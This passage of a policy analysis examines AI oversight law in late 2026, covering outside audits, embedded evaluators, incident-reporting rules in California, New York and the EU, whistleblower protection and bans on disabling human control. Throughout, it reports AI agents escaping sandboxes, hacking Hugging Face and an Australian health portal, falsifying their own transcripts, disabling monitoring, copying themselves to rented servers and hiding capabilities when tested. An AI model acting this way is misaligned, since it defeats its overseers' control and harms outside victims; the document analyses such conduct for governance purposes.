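The exception for companies that search for an outside evaluator and fail to find one is reasonable while there are few evaluators. But a company that offers little access and demands strict secrecy may find that no good evaluator wants the job. The AI Office should therefore ask what terms the company offered as well as how long it searched.

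### The federal government's voluntary approach

Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026 invites developers to let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), and agencies had until August 1 to design the arrangement. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* notes that the government had previously considered a 90-day review. The order disclaims mandatory licensing for both the development and release of models.

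The order deals with cybersecurity, and Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that it gives no specifics on safety testing. Cybersecurity tests provide some evidence about loss of control, because a model that can break into networks can also spread through them, but they do not show whether it would resist a shutdown. The Commerce Department already had a voluntary programme for testing models before release, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

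Companies may find the arrangement hard to refuse. Mondaq expects it to be close to mandatory in practice because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. TechTarget (2026) also questions whether companies that want federal contracts can refuse. OpenAI's reluctant delay of GPT-5.6 at the government's request supports this view. But even if companies feel they have to take part, that doesn't give the public a right to the results.

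The White House Accord of September 2026 is broader and also voluntary. Its signatories promised to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Because of the word "or", a company could keep the second promise by hiring someone either to test its models for loss of control or to confirm that it follows its own procedures.

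#### The Great American AI Act and state audits

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would make audits compulsory nationwide. Members of Congress publish such drafts to collect comments before introducing a bill. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and discipline auditors who broke them. It would also require large frontier developers to hire a licensed auditor twice a year and provide unredacted records and access to staff.

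The auditor would also judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate. In Illinois, by contrast, a company that follows a weak framework can still get a clean report. The center would review audit results and could refer matters to the Attorney General.

A federal audit requirement could displace state ones. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan also wrote, would limit state laws, including those on outside audits. Illinois's audit duty would be an obvious candidate, though lawyers could argue over whether a duty enacted in July 2026 that first applies in 2028 is one of the "new" obligations the bill bars. Trahan's reported revision would avoid that question.

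Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer comply with federal rules instead of the state's if state officials designate them as equivalent. The federal rules must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as those the state requires.

| Instrument | Is outside review compulsory? | What the outsider examines |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers | Compliance with the act's framework and publication duties |
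| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Risks of an AI system, or controls needed to comply with state law |
| EU Code of Practice | For signatories, with two exceptions | The model |
| Executive Order 14,409 | No | The model, chiefly its cyber capabilities |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Yes, twice a year, for large frontier developers | Compliance, and whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
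| White House Accord | No | The company's safety practices |

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment. Outside evaluators usually test a model shortly before its release, and such a test may miss how the company uses the model internally. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's "embedded" evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch training, question staff and see how the company builds and uses its models.

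Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The choice caused some doubt. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money.

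Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing unnamed sources, that as late as October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that its previous evaluators control their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. Faculty's appointment makes that exception important. OpenAI said it only removes confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

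Employees also need to be free to talk to evaluators, because even an evaluator who works in the company's offices learns little if staff are afraid to speak to her. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalizing contracts with assessors.

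The clearest results so far come from METR, the non-profit that investigated the July attack. METR's *Updates* lists outside reviews, published in October and November, of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. It also describes a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee stress-tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March, so the September pledges may not be the reason for these later reviews and tests.

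### Would an audit catch a dangerous model?

#### Models that recognize tests

An auditor's independence does not protect against a model that recognizes a test and hides what it can do, because the model responds to signs of a test, not to who pays the tester. The compliance auditor has the same problem indirectly. If Heron held back during the company's replication tests, her audit would still confirm that the company ran those tests as promised. Some of OpenAI's agents in July were working out how their automated scorer operated, so it would be unwise to assume that models ignore how they are graded.

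Supporters of outside testing can argue that better access helps. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before they act. This text may show that a model suspects it is being tested. But the model may also leave that suspicion out, so finding no mention of it is only weak evidence that the model did not suspect a test.

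Examining the safeguards is better than examining the model's intentions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes guidance on whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. Human testers can help answer that by trying to get harmful actions past the company's monitoring. If they succeed, the company has a weakness to fix, however well its models behave in tests. A more inventive model might still get past monitoring that stops the testers.

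#### Auditors who depend on the companies

An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee does not depend on her findings. Illinois does not require companies to change auditors periodically. It also does not define "financial interest", so a company could argue that a consulting partnership like Accenture's is not one. California's broader rule covers any business relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence.

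Defenders of this arrangement can point out that companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, and that the alternative may be no audit at all. In a proposal for federal regulation quoted by the California committee, Anthropic suggests using government money or a common fund so that no evaluator depends on any one developer. This would be a real improvement, but evaluators would still depend on developers for access to their models. METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. An evaluator that annoys a company could lose both, unless a law guarantees access.

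#### Missing standards

Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but few exist for AI safety. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents. Technology trade associations made a similar argument against AB 1405, calling the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same developer and disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate, with no accepted way to settle the disagreement.

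Anthropic replied in 2024 that the way to develop standards is to build a trial system and learn from it. The 2028 start in Illinois leaves some time for this. The objection is also weaker against compliance audits. An auditor can find that a company promised 100 replication tests and ran only 20 without any science of loss of control. Judging whether 100 tests were enough would require that science, but Illinois does not ask auditors to do so.

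#### Yearly audits of short-lived models

METR lists evaluations of three OpenAI models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, in less than eleven months, so a yearly audit could describe how a company handled a model it has already replaced. Auditing every six months, as in the federal draft, would shorten the delay but not remove it.

Supporters respond by proposing to assess the company instead of each model. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced regular assessments of the loss-of-control risk from each company as a whole, based partly on information requested from the companies. The Illinois audit also covers the company's procedures and internal controls, which usually last longer than a model.

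OpenAI's failure to act on what one of its teams had seen in late May was a fault of this lasting kind. An auditor could have noticed the problem at any time if warnings had been getting lost for a year or more. If the problem was new, an auditor would have had about six weeks to find it before the attack, and an evaluator already working inside the company would have had a much better chance of finding it.

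## Incident reporting and whistleblower protection

Reporting laws require developers to tell a public authority when something has gone wrong, including at times when evaluators have no access to the company. California has required this since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that define the reportable events in the same words. The EU separately requires it for the most capable models. Employees can also report what their company leaves out, and California and the EU protect some of them from retaliation.

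The July attack on Hugging Face is a test of these rules. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude that the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report it. The Institute for Law and AI, where Arnold directs the work on US law, finds in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU's duty is broader but uncertain. OpenAI did report the attack to the EU's AI Office.

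### California's critical safety incidents

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The statute's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers:

- Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, if this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
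- A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer's controls or monitoring, subject to further conditions.

The second item adds little, because a government would hear about a catastrophe without a report.

The item on loss of control has a much lower threshold, since one injured person is enough. Suppose a frontier model directing forklifts in a warehouse fails to follow a command to stop, and a forklift breaks a worker's arm. The model's developer would probably have to report that. If the forklift had missed the worker, this item would not apply, even though the failure of control would be the same. The duty to report falls on the developer rather than the warehouse operator, and the developer may never hear about the accident.

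### The clause on deception, word by word

Only the item on deception requires no harm, so early warnings depend on it. An event must meet every part of that clause to qualify.

A reportable incident must involve a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. LawAI points out that public data do not confirm whether the research model behind most of the July attack was that large. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, to a lesser extent.

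The statute requires the model to use "deceptive techniques" but does not define the term. Arnold and Llerena think the July agents may have used such techniques, since they bypassed restrictions and tried to complete their developer's test with stolen information. But one could also say the agents simply used every available means, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. A month later, METR and Redwood published an investigation that found agents had falsified entries in their own records, which is much better evidence of deception than the theft.

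The deception must be "against the frontier developer". Using stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face doesn't count, because it deceived Hugging Face rather than OpenAI. Falsified records count if OpenAI's staff or monitoring systems were meant to rely on them.

The clause covers only deception intended "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox through a software flaw defeats a control without necessarily deceiving anyone. In the earlier example, the agent that copied itself to a rented server paid openly with the company's card, so its developer would have nothing to report under this clause. OpenAI could argue that the July escape was not deceptive and that the falsifications were too trivial to subvert anything. The first point is stronger than the second, because a false transcript interferes with monitoring even if someone later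 spots it.

#### The exclusion for evaluations

The event must also happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so researchers do not have to report every experiment that elicits deception.

The words "this behavior" refer to deception against the developer's controls, so the exclusion does not cover all evaluations. OpenAI designed the July test to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI did not plan for an attack on a real company, so they consider this element arguably met. The exclusion is narrower than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, which covers structured testing in general.

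A harder case would be one in which a tester asks Heron, the invented model, to mislead its monitoring system, and Heron does so and then escapes to a real server. The statute doesn't settle whether the escape still counts as part of the evaluation. The developer could argue that everything began in the context of an evaluation designed to elicit deception, while the state could reply that this context ended when Heron left the test environment.

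#### Materially increased catastrophic risk

Finally, the deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena regard this as the hardest element to satisfy. The July attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They accept that the agents' hacking skill made them more dangerous, but most improvements in AI models also make them more dangerous.

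A reasonable argument on the other side is that the July agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which appear in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Only the scale of the harm fell short of that definition. The word "increased" causes another difficulty, because an incident may reveal an existing danger without increasing the risk. A developer that wants to avoid reporting can choose the stricter reading, which requires the risk itself to have increased.

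This requirement also defeats much of the purpose of reporting. It usually takes an investigation to learn what an incident implies about future catastrophes. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires this knowledge before a report is made, even though the report is supposed to help produce it.

#### What the state decided

California officials took the narrow view. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke sixteen days before METR and Redwood published their findings about falsified records, so his judgment may have rested on incomplete facts. But the office later told the same outlet that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

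A later discovery fits the clause better than the July attack. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, and they would clearly have interfered with the developer's monitoring. The dispute would then be about deception and catastrophic risk. If OpenAI found only that the agents could do this, the clause would not apply, because it requires a model that "uses" such techniques.

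State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the July attack. This is plausible, because SB 1047 listed a model's autonomous behaviour and the critical failure of controls as reportable events, and both fit the attack. But it also required that the event demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made a similar argument.

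### Deadlines in California and New York

A developer in California must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to LexBlog. Depending on the danger, that could be the police or a public safety agency.

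The 24-hour rule is weaker than it looks because it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If a developer loses control of a model that is about to injure someone, the item on loss of control does not apply until the injury occurs, so the 24-hour deadline does not start before then unless the model also meets the clause on deception.

Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. The shorter deadline would help officials respond while an incident is still under way, but it would not have changed whether the July incident had to be reported, because the definition of a reportable incident is the same. OpenAI announced its agents' role the day after it identified them, so it would have met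 either deadline if the law had required a report.

### The EU's reporting duties

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- A death, or serious harm to someone's health.
- A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
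- A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.
- Serious harm to property or the environment.

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with particular uses and didn't adapt it when they added the rules on general-purpose models. LawAI thinks that only harm to property could plausibly describe the July attack, and that "property" here appears to mean physical objects. On that reading, an attack that damaged no equipment would not be a serious incident. (SB 53 expressly includes intangible property, but the damage has to exceed $1 billion.)

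The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents. Its examples include cyberattacks and the exfiltration of a model's parameters, whether by the model itself or by someone else. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but they show how the Commission, which alone enforces these rules, intends to apply them.

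LawAI interprets a breach "related to the model" to include one that the model carries out, as when it exfiltrates itself, though the phrase could be read to cover only attacks on the model. The Code of Practice supports LawAI's reading, because it calls for a report if a model's involvement directly or indirectly led to a serious cybersecurity breach, and it treats cyberattacks by models as a systemic risk.

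#### Measure 9.3 of the Code

Measure 9.3 replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for companies that have signed the Code. Except in unusual circumstances, a company has two days to send its first report if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted, five if the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach, ten if somebody died, and fifteen if it caused other serious harm. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company must then update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

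Under the Code's rules on self-exfiltration, a signatory would have five days to tell the AI Office after its staff discovered that the agent in the earlier example had copied its weights to a rented server. California law would not require the same company to report the incident, because nobody was hurt and the agent deceived nobody.

OpenAI has signed the Code, so its deadline for reporting the July attack would have been July 25, five days after it identified its agents' involvement. Whether it had to report depends first on whether the breach was "serious". LawAI points to three signs that it was: the agents escaped from isolation, hundreds of them joined the attack, and transcripts were falsified.

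The duty to report also depends on whether the Act covers the models involved. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers the main one, an unreleased research model. But another, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released publicly on July 9, before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. Because indirect involvement is enough, LawAI considers Sol the more natural trigger for a report, which would then have to cover the research model too. An otherwise identical attack by unreleased models alone might never be reported to the AI Office.

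OpenAI did not report an earlier incident at RubyGems, a registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded the registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI reasonably suggests that companies may be inclined to read the reporting duty narrowly, although one case cannot show why OpenAI did not report the incident.

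#### Article 73

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. This duty will matter in practice from December 2027, when the rules for high-risk systems begin to apply. If the agent that dispatches ambulances closes an emergency call by mistake and the caller dies, the company that sells the agent must report the death as soon as it establishes or suspects that the agent caused it, and no later than ten days after learning of it. The company would have two days if the agent seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and fifteen for most other incidents.

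The company must also investigate, and until it informs the authorities, it may not alter the agent in a way that could hide the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Article 73 would not have covered the July attack, because OpenAI's agents were not a high-risk system.

| Rule | Who must report | Recipient | Deadline | Was the July attack covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
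| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority for imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Probably not, mainly because of the words "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Not yet in force; same definition as SB 53 |
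| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office | Without undue delay | Uncertain; depends on the meaning of "serious incident" and on the models involved |
| Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 | Signatories | AI Office | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, through GPT-5.6 Sol |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 2 to 15 days | No |

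### The Australian Medicare case

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government health portal connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on September 10, between ten days and almost six weeks later.

No death or injury is known to have resulted, so SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident unless the agents also deceived the company in the way the fourth item describes. Under the Code, OpenAI would have had five days to report the incident if it was a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI could argue that an attack on an Australian portal posed no risk to the EU market. LawAI notes that OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office.

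Even a prompt report under these rules would have gone to officials in Sacramento or Brussels. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Article 55 do not require a developer to warn the victim, though other laws, such as those on data breaches, may. The victim needs the information most urgently, because it can fix the vulnerability, change its passwords and find out whose records were exposed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but a government department that fails to detect one has to wait until the developer chooses to tell it.

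### What authorities can do with a report

A report under SB 53 may be only a few lines long. The developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, say whether it involved internal use, and add a "short and plain" description. The developer doesn't have to update the report, and nothing in SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation, according to LawAI. Such a report on the July attack could have left out how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether its staff had seen warning signs. Arnold and Llerena list these among the most important questions for judging how worrying the attack was.

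California's *SB 53* keeps most of the information confidential by exempting incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks and employees' reports from the state's public records law. According to LawAI, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general can pass incident reports to federal officials, lawmakers, the governor and other relevant agencies in California. The two offices have no authority to share them with other developers that might have the same weakness. The public gets an annual summary of combined figures.

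Some secrecy is necessary because a report may describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and companies will write more candidly if their rivals can't read their reports. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the law works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reports. An absence of reports could mean that nothing reportable happened, or that companies kept quiet.

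The EU's AI Office can respond to a report by demanding information and, if necessary, requiring corrective measures. The AI Act also allows the Commission to share confidential information with governments outside the EU under suitable agreements. American officials could therefore learn about an incident at a California company from the Commission.

#### The California lawsuit

An authority can also investigate without a report. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack and other incidents. His complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

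California Attorney General Rob Bonta had subpoena powers but complains that they produced little. The state's complaint describes OpenAI's response as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI told AP that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

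CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state's suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law. This fits the state's view that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Attorney General Bonta can still seek an order that changes how OpenAI tests its models, but he has to prove a nuisance or an unfair practice, which is much harder than proving that a company missed a reporting deadline.

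### Proposals for wider reporting

In August OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Governor Newsom then ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including a broader definition of critical safety incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November an expert panel Newsom appointed proposed that companies report more kinds of incidents, and do so within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

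LawAI has proposed amendments that would require a developer to report whenever a model circumvents its controls or carries out an autonomous cyberattack, or when anyone gains unauthorized access to unreleased weights, whether or not harm follows. Engineers can observe these events, so a company wouldn't need to assess catastrophic risk before reporting. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including small and unreleased ones, because more efficient training methods will probably produce dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

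The main objection to a wide reporting duty is that officials could receive more minor reports than they can handle. An agent may try a forbidden command hundreds of times a day, and someone reading the duty literally might count each success as a circumvented control. Arnold and Llerena answer that a wide duty is tolerable if the reports are short, and that only the most serious events need a fast response. Companies could report the others periodically and in aggregate. This seems workable, though someone would still have to decide which events are serious enough for a fast response.

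A broader duty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a developer that monitors its agents poorly will find fewer to report than a careful one. LawAI therefore wants a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures. For the EU, it also suggests protecting companies from sanctions when they report, as aviation authorities do with pilots. The Code already provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Full protection would encourage companies to report more candidly, but it would be hard to defend if a company ignored months of warnings and then escaped punishment by reporting the incident promptly.

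### Whistleblower protection

#### California

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against these employees, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.

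A covered employee may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The Office of Emergency Services is not on this list, although its reporting mechanism is open to the public as well as companies, according to California Governor's Office (2025). Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, as Onit's *California Frontier AI Act* notes, and they must give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

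SB 53's definition of a covered employee leaves out people who may well notice a problem first. The accountant whose question about a rental charge exposed the copied agent was not responsible for managing safety risks, so SB 53 would not have protected her if she had gone to the attorney general. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but the company may not have broken any law, since it did not have to report the copy.

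The list of recipients matters too. Outside evaluators are not on it. This part of the law would therefore probably not have protected the conversations with evaluators that, in the view of two employees OpenAI dismissed in October, cost them their jobs. (OpenAI disputes this.)

Newsom's panel recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. That would help people who test models on short contracts and those who feel able to speak only after leaving. As CalMatters describes it, the proposal covers who is protected, so the limits on where whistleblowers may take their information could remain.

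#### The European Union

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects anyone who learned of a breach through work, including contractors, former employees, trainees and job applicants. To be protected, whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They can report within the company or directly to a public authority, and the AI Office has an online channel for anonymous reports.

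A whistleblower can also go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. SB 53's own protection does not cover disclosures to journalists.

The EU protects far more people than California does, but only when they report breaches, including suspected and likely future ones. California's SB 53 also protects warnings about serious dangers that involve no breach. This difference matters for internal research models, because if the AI Act does not apply to a model before release, an employee who reports that it has escaped may not be reporting a breach of the Act.

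The directive works through the national laws of EU member states, while many of the people who build the most capable models work in California. An engineer in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but if her employer then dismisses her, she will probably struggle to enforce a European right in an American court.

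## Bans on disabling human control and on developing certain systems

Vietnam's AI law expressly forbids switching off an AI system's monitoring. A ban like this strengthens the case of an employee who reports a colleague for doing so. Other prohibitions keep machines from making a particular decision, such as whether to use nuclear weapons. Bans on developing certain systems would go furthest, but so far they have only been proposed, in bills and public appeals.

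### Vietnam's ban on disabling oversight

Article 7(4) of Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence forbids "obstructing, disabling, or falsifying human oversight, intervention, and control mechanisms" that the law provides for, according to the translation in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The ban has applied since March 1, 2026, according to LuatVietnam's *06 prohibited acts in artificial intelligence activities from March 1, 2026*.

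The law applies to Vietnamese organizations and individuals, and to foreign ones that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. Those activities include research and development, so the ban can apply before a product reaches the market. It can also apply to individual employees, whereas most duties in other AI laws fall on companies. AI activities solely for defence, security or cryptography are exempt.

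Suppose an ambulance service in Hanoi uses the dispatching agent from the earlier example. A supervisor turns off the alerts that let dispatchers overrule the agent because the alerts slow down the work. She has disabled a means of intervention, and paragraph 4 does not require harm or an intent to cause it. The same article's ban on deceiving people with simulated persons or events requires both intent and serious harm. The word "falsifying" would probably also cover a manager who signs off on checks that nobody carried out.

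The scope of the ban in paragraph 4 depends on which mechanisms the law "provides for". Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight and intervention, and requires deployers to keep intervention possible during use. Article 4 sets out the broader principle that people must be able to intervene in all decisions and actions of AI systems. If only Article 14 counts, disabling the monitoring of an agent outside the high-risk category may not breach paragraph 4. If Article 4 counts too, the ban covers nearly every system. The narrower reading seems more likely, because a general principle does not identify any mechanism to disable.

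The ban applies to people and organizations, so it is less useful against a system that resists control on its own. If the agent disables its own monitoring, nobody has clearly violated paragraph 4 unless a person instructed the agent to do it. The company might still have to suspend the system under the separate rules on serious incidents.

Paragraph 6 forbids exploiting research, testing or auditing to break the law. A Vietnamese developer therefore could not excuse a deliberate attack by calling it an experiment. But the word "exploiting" suggests abuse, so the paragraph might not cover a test that got out of control, as OpenAI's did in July. Article 7 itself sets no penalties.

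Vietnam's government originally wanted to ban some systems as well as acts. A November 2025 draft had an "unacceptable-risk" category, which included technologies that might cause serious, irreparable harm to national security or public safety. According to Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks*, the draft would have prohibited developing or using these systems in any form. The law passed in December has only high-, medium- and low-risk categories. It still prohibits developing AI for certain harmful purposes, but this does not cover a dangerous system developed without such a purpose.

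### The European Union's list of banned practices

The EU has no equivalent of Vietnam's paragraph 4. From December 2027, a supermarket chain that disables human oversight of its screening agent will breach its duties as a deployer, but the AI Act does not separately prohibit the manager from disabling that oversight. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would treat sabotage of a shutdown as grounds for an emergency order. It would penalize companies that lack a shutdown capability or defy an order, but not the saboteur.

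Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans practices such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. It does not address loss of control, self-replication or shutdown resistance. Its closest provision bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A lawyer might apply this ban to an agent that deceives its overseer into leaving it running, but that would stretch a rule about manipulating people to cover the control of machines. It would also not cover an agent that disables the stop command without deceiving anyone.

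Violations of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission must review each year whether the list of banned practices needs changing, and could propose adding a practice such as releasing a model that its provider cannot shut down.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The US defence authorization act for 2025 declares it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The act sets no penalty for breaching the policy, and the presidents' statement is a political commitment rather than a treaty.

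Such a rule is easier to define than a ban on a capability, because determining whether a system can launch a missile without an officer doesn't require measuring its intelligence. But a human decision may be a weak safeguard, since a president with ten minutes to respond to an attack reported by an AI system may depend almost entirely on that system's assessment.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

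On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, describes the bill's aim as preventing companies from "building machines humans cannot control".

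*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence. The first covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Under either definition, the ban would apply even if the system had never tried to do anything harmful.

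On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that is about as capable as people across most intellectual work. If Brockman was right, the word "match" in the summary's definition would arguably have made it cover a product already on sale, and a new federal agency would have had to supervise that product's destruction.

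Reports on the bill as unveiled on September 23 describe a higher threshold. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) refers to a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* refers to one superior to humans in most domains. Under these descriptions, a model that only matches most professionals would fall outside this part of the definition.

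#### The pause and the new department

According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The EU uses the same threshold, but companies that exceed it there can continue development with extra duties. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's threshold for advanced systems is ten times higher, according to CongressDocket.

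The temporary pause would have no fixed end date. It would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had established rules and a process for reviewing models. A president could prolong it by leaving the department's posts empty, and Congress could do the same by refusing to fund the department.

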